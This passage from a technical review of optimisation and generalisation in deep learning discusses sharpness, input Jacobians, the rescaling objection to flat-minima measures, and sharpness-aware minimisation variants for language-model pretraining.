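In their experiments, the two gradients were strongly correlated in both a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates and smaller batches made both gradients smaller. The theory predicts this because stochastic gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats such stability arguments as one of the two main ways to derive flatness-based bounds, and places most of the remaining bounds in the PAC-Bayesian family, which averages over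 random changes to the weights.

The bound is loose, though. At a learning rate of 0.1, Ma and Ying's stability condition limits the average squared derivative for each weight to 20. For a million weights, this allows a trace of up to 20 million.

### Does sharpness matter apart from the Jacobian?

MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, argue that flatness helps only if it comes with a small input Jacobian. The Gauss-Newton matrix contains products of the layers' Jacobians, so they expect its largest eigenvalue to rise and fall with the spectral norm of J. They give three reasons this relationship may fail: H may vanish, the derivatives of each layer with respect to its own weights may change, and the first layer's Jacobian does not appear in the products.

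Several of their experiments show these exceptions. An 18-layer ResNet trained without weight decay ended with almost zero sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian and generalisation gap, because its confident predictions had driven H towards zero. Adding weight decay led to a sharper minimum and better generalisation. Label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup all reduced the Jacobian, at least at moderate strengths, but did not reduce sharpness, while SAM reduced both. Across these methods the generalisation gap followed the Jacobian more closely than it followed sharpness.

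In a small regression task with Gaussian activation functions, the smoother fits had an average Jacobian norm of 84, compared with 327 for the rougher ones. But the smoother fits lay in sharper minima (sharpness of about 18,400 compared with 13,500, with large spreads). Their first-layer weights were much smaller, with a norm of 0.56 compared with 9.09. This agrees with the inequality above, in which a small W allows a small input Jacobian even if the weight derivatives are large.

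There was also an exception that counts against the Jacobian. At the highest learning rate, larger batches lowered the ResNet's Jacobian norm while the gap grew. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that J varied more between training points in those networks. Their generalisation bound has a term for this variation:

average error ≤ r · (Lip(f\*) + max_i(‖J(x_i)‖₂ + V_i))

Here f\* is the true function and Lip(f\*) its greatest steepness, V_i is the variation of J within distance r of training example i, and r is a radius at which balls around the training examples cover all the data. The term V_i rules out hidden spikes, which the bound of Munn and colleagues does not. But r shrinks very slowly as the number of training examples grows. For 50,000 examples spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, the formula for r gives about 1.6 at 95% confidence, while a single ball of radius 1.58 at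 the centre covers the whole cube. Dauphin and colleagues do not evaluate the bound on real networks.

To compare input and parameter penalties, MacDonald and colleagues trained networks at a low learning rate and penalised the Frobenius norm of either the input Jacobian or the parameter Jacobian. Earlier work had shown that the parameter penalty repairs some of the damage from a low learning rate. Increasing the strength of either penalty lowered both the input Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap, which supports the claim that the parameter penalty acts partly through the input Jacobian. These results do not show which penalty makes a better classifier, because the gap is measured as the difference between training and test loss, and a higher training loss can shrink that difference. Jastrzębski and colleagues' accuracy figures mostly favour the parameter penalty.

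### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that sharpness depends on how a network is parameterised. The rescaling that complicated the Gaussian noise penalty is an example. For f = w₂ max(0, w₁x) with x = 1, half the squared error and a perfect fit, the trace of the weight Hessian is w₁² + w₂². Changing w₁ from 1 to 10 and w₂ from 1 to 0.1 raises the trace from 2 to 100.01 but leaves the function unchanged, so a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) similarly shows that a minimum becomes arbitrarily sharp if one weight matrix is small enough.

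This objection does not apply to the input Jacobian, which depends only on the function. In the example, ∂f/∂x is 1 both times. The first-layer inequality is also unaffected, because w₁ grows tenfold and the derivative with respect to w₁ shrinks tenfold, which keeps their product at 1. Only the looser version, which uses the trace over all the weights, becomes uninformative.

Ma and Ying reply that training does not find such lopsided networks. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so layers that start balanced stay balanced. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, the first layer's norm rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps, then levelled off at 2.27. This supports sharpness as a description of networks trained in the usual way, but not as a general measure of how well a network will generalise.

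Other researchers have tried to build the invariance into the measure. Williams and Roberts (2023), in *G-TRACER*, divide each weight's squared gradient by a running average of its past values, so the effect of rescaling a layer largely cancels. They report competitive results on vision and language benchmarks. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) defines an invariant measure based on the entropy of the loss Hessian, and notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

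### Sharpness penalties in 2025 and 2026

SAM works well for images but poorly for pretraining language models. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-million-parameter transformer on web text and found that SAM typically had a worse validation loss than the standard optimiser, AdamW, throughout training.

They attribute the failure to the two parts of the Hessian. The gradient of SAM's penalty is the weight Hessian times the direction of the loss gradient, so it splits into a Gauss-Newton part and a nonlinear-modelling-error part. In vision transformers, the two were of similar size for most of training. In language models, the Gauss-Newton part dominated, and the model can reduce it by becoming overconfident, whether its predictions are right or wrong. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions.

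Their remedy, Functional-SAM, evaluates the parameter Jacobian at the perturbed weights but g at the original ones, which removes the Gauss-Newton part to first order. It beat AdamW and SAM at equal numbers of steps, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Each step takes about twice the computation of an AdamW step, so the comparison with AdamW does not show an advantage at equal computation.

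The result fits well with Dauphin and colleagues' ablation. Because the Gauss-Newton part cancels over sampled labels, their trace penalty also changes the weights only through the network's own second derivatives. In both cases, the method that worked regularised the parameter Jacobian and did not reward overconfidence.

It is much less clear whether the resulting minimum has to be flat. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy, calibration and robustness. On synthetic classification tasks, tighter decision boundaries could make the minimum sharper even when the network generalised perfectly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that the flat-minima account leaves out the amount of training data, and suggests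 that flat minima may generalise badly when data are scarce.
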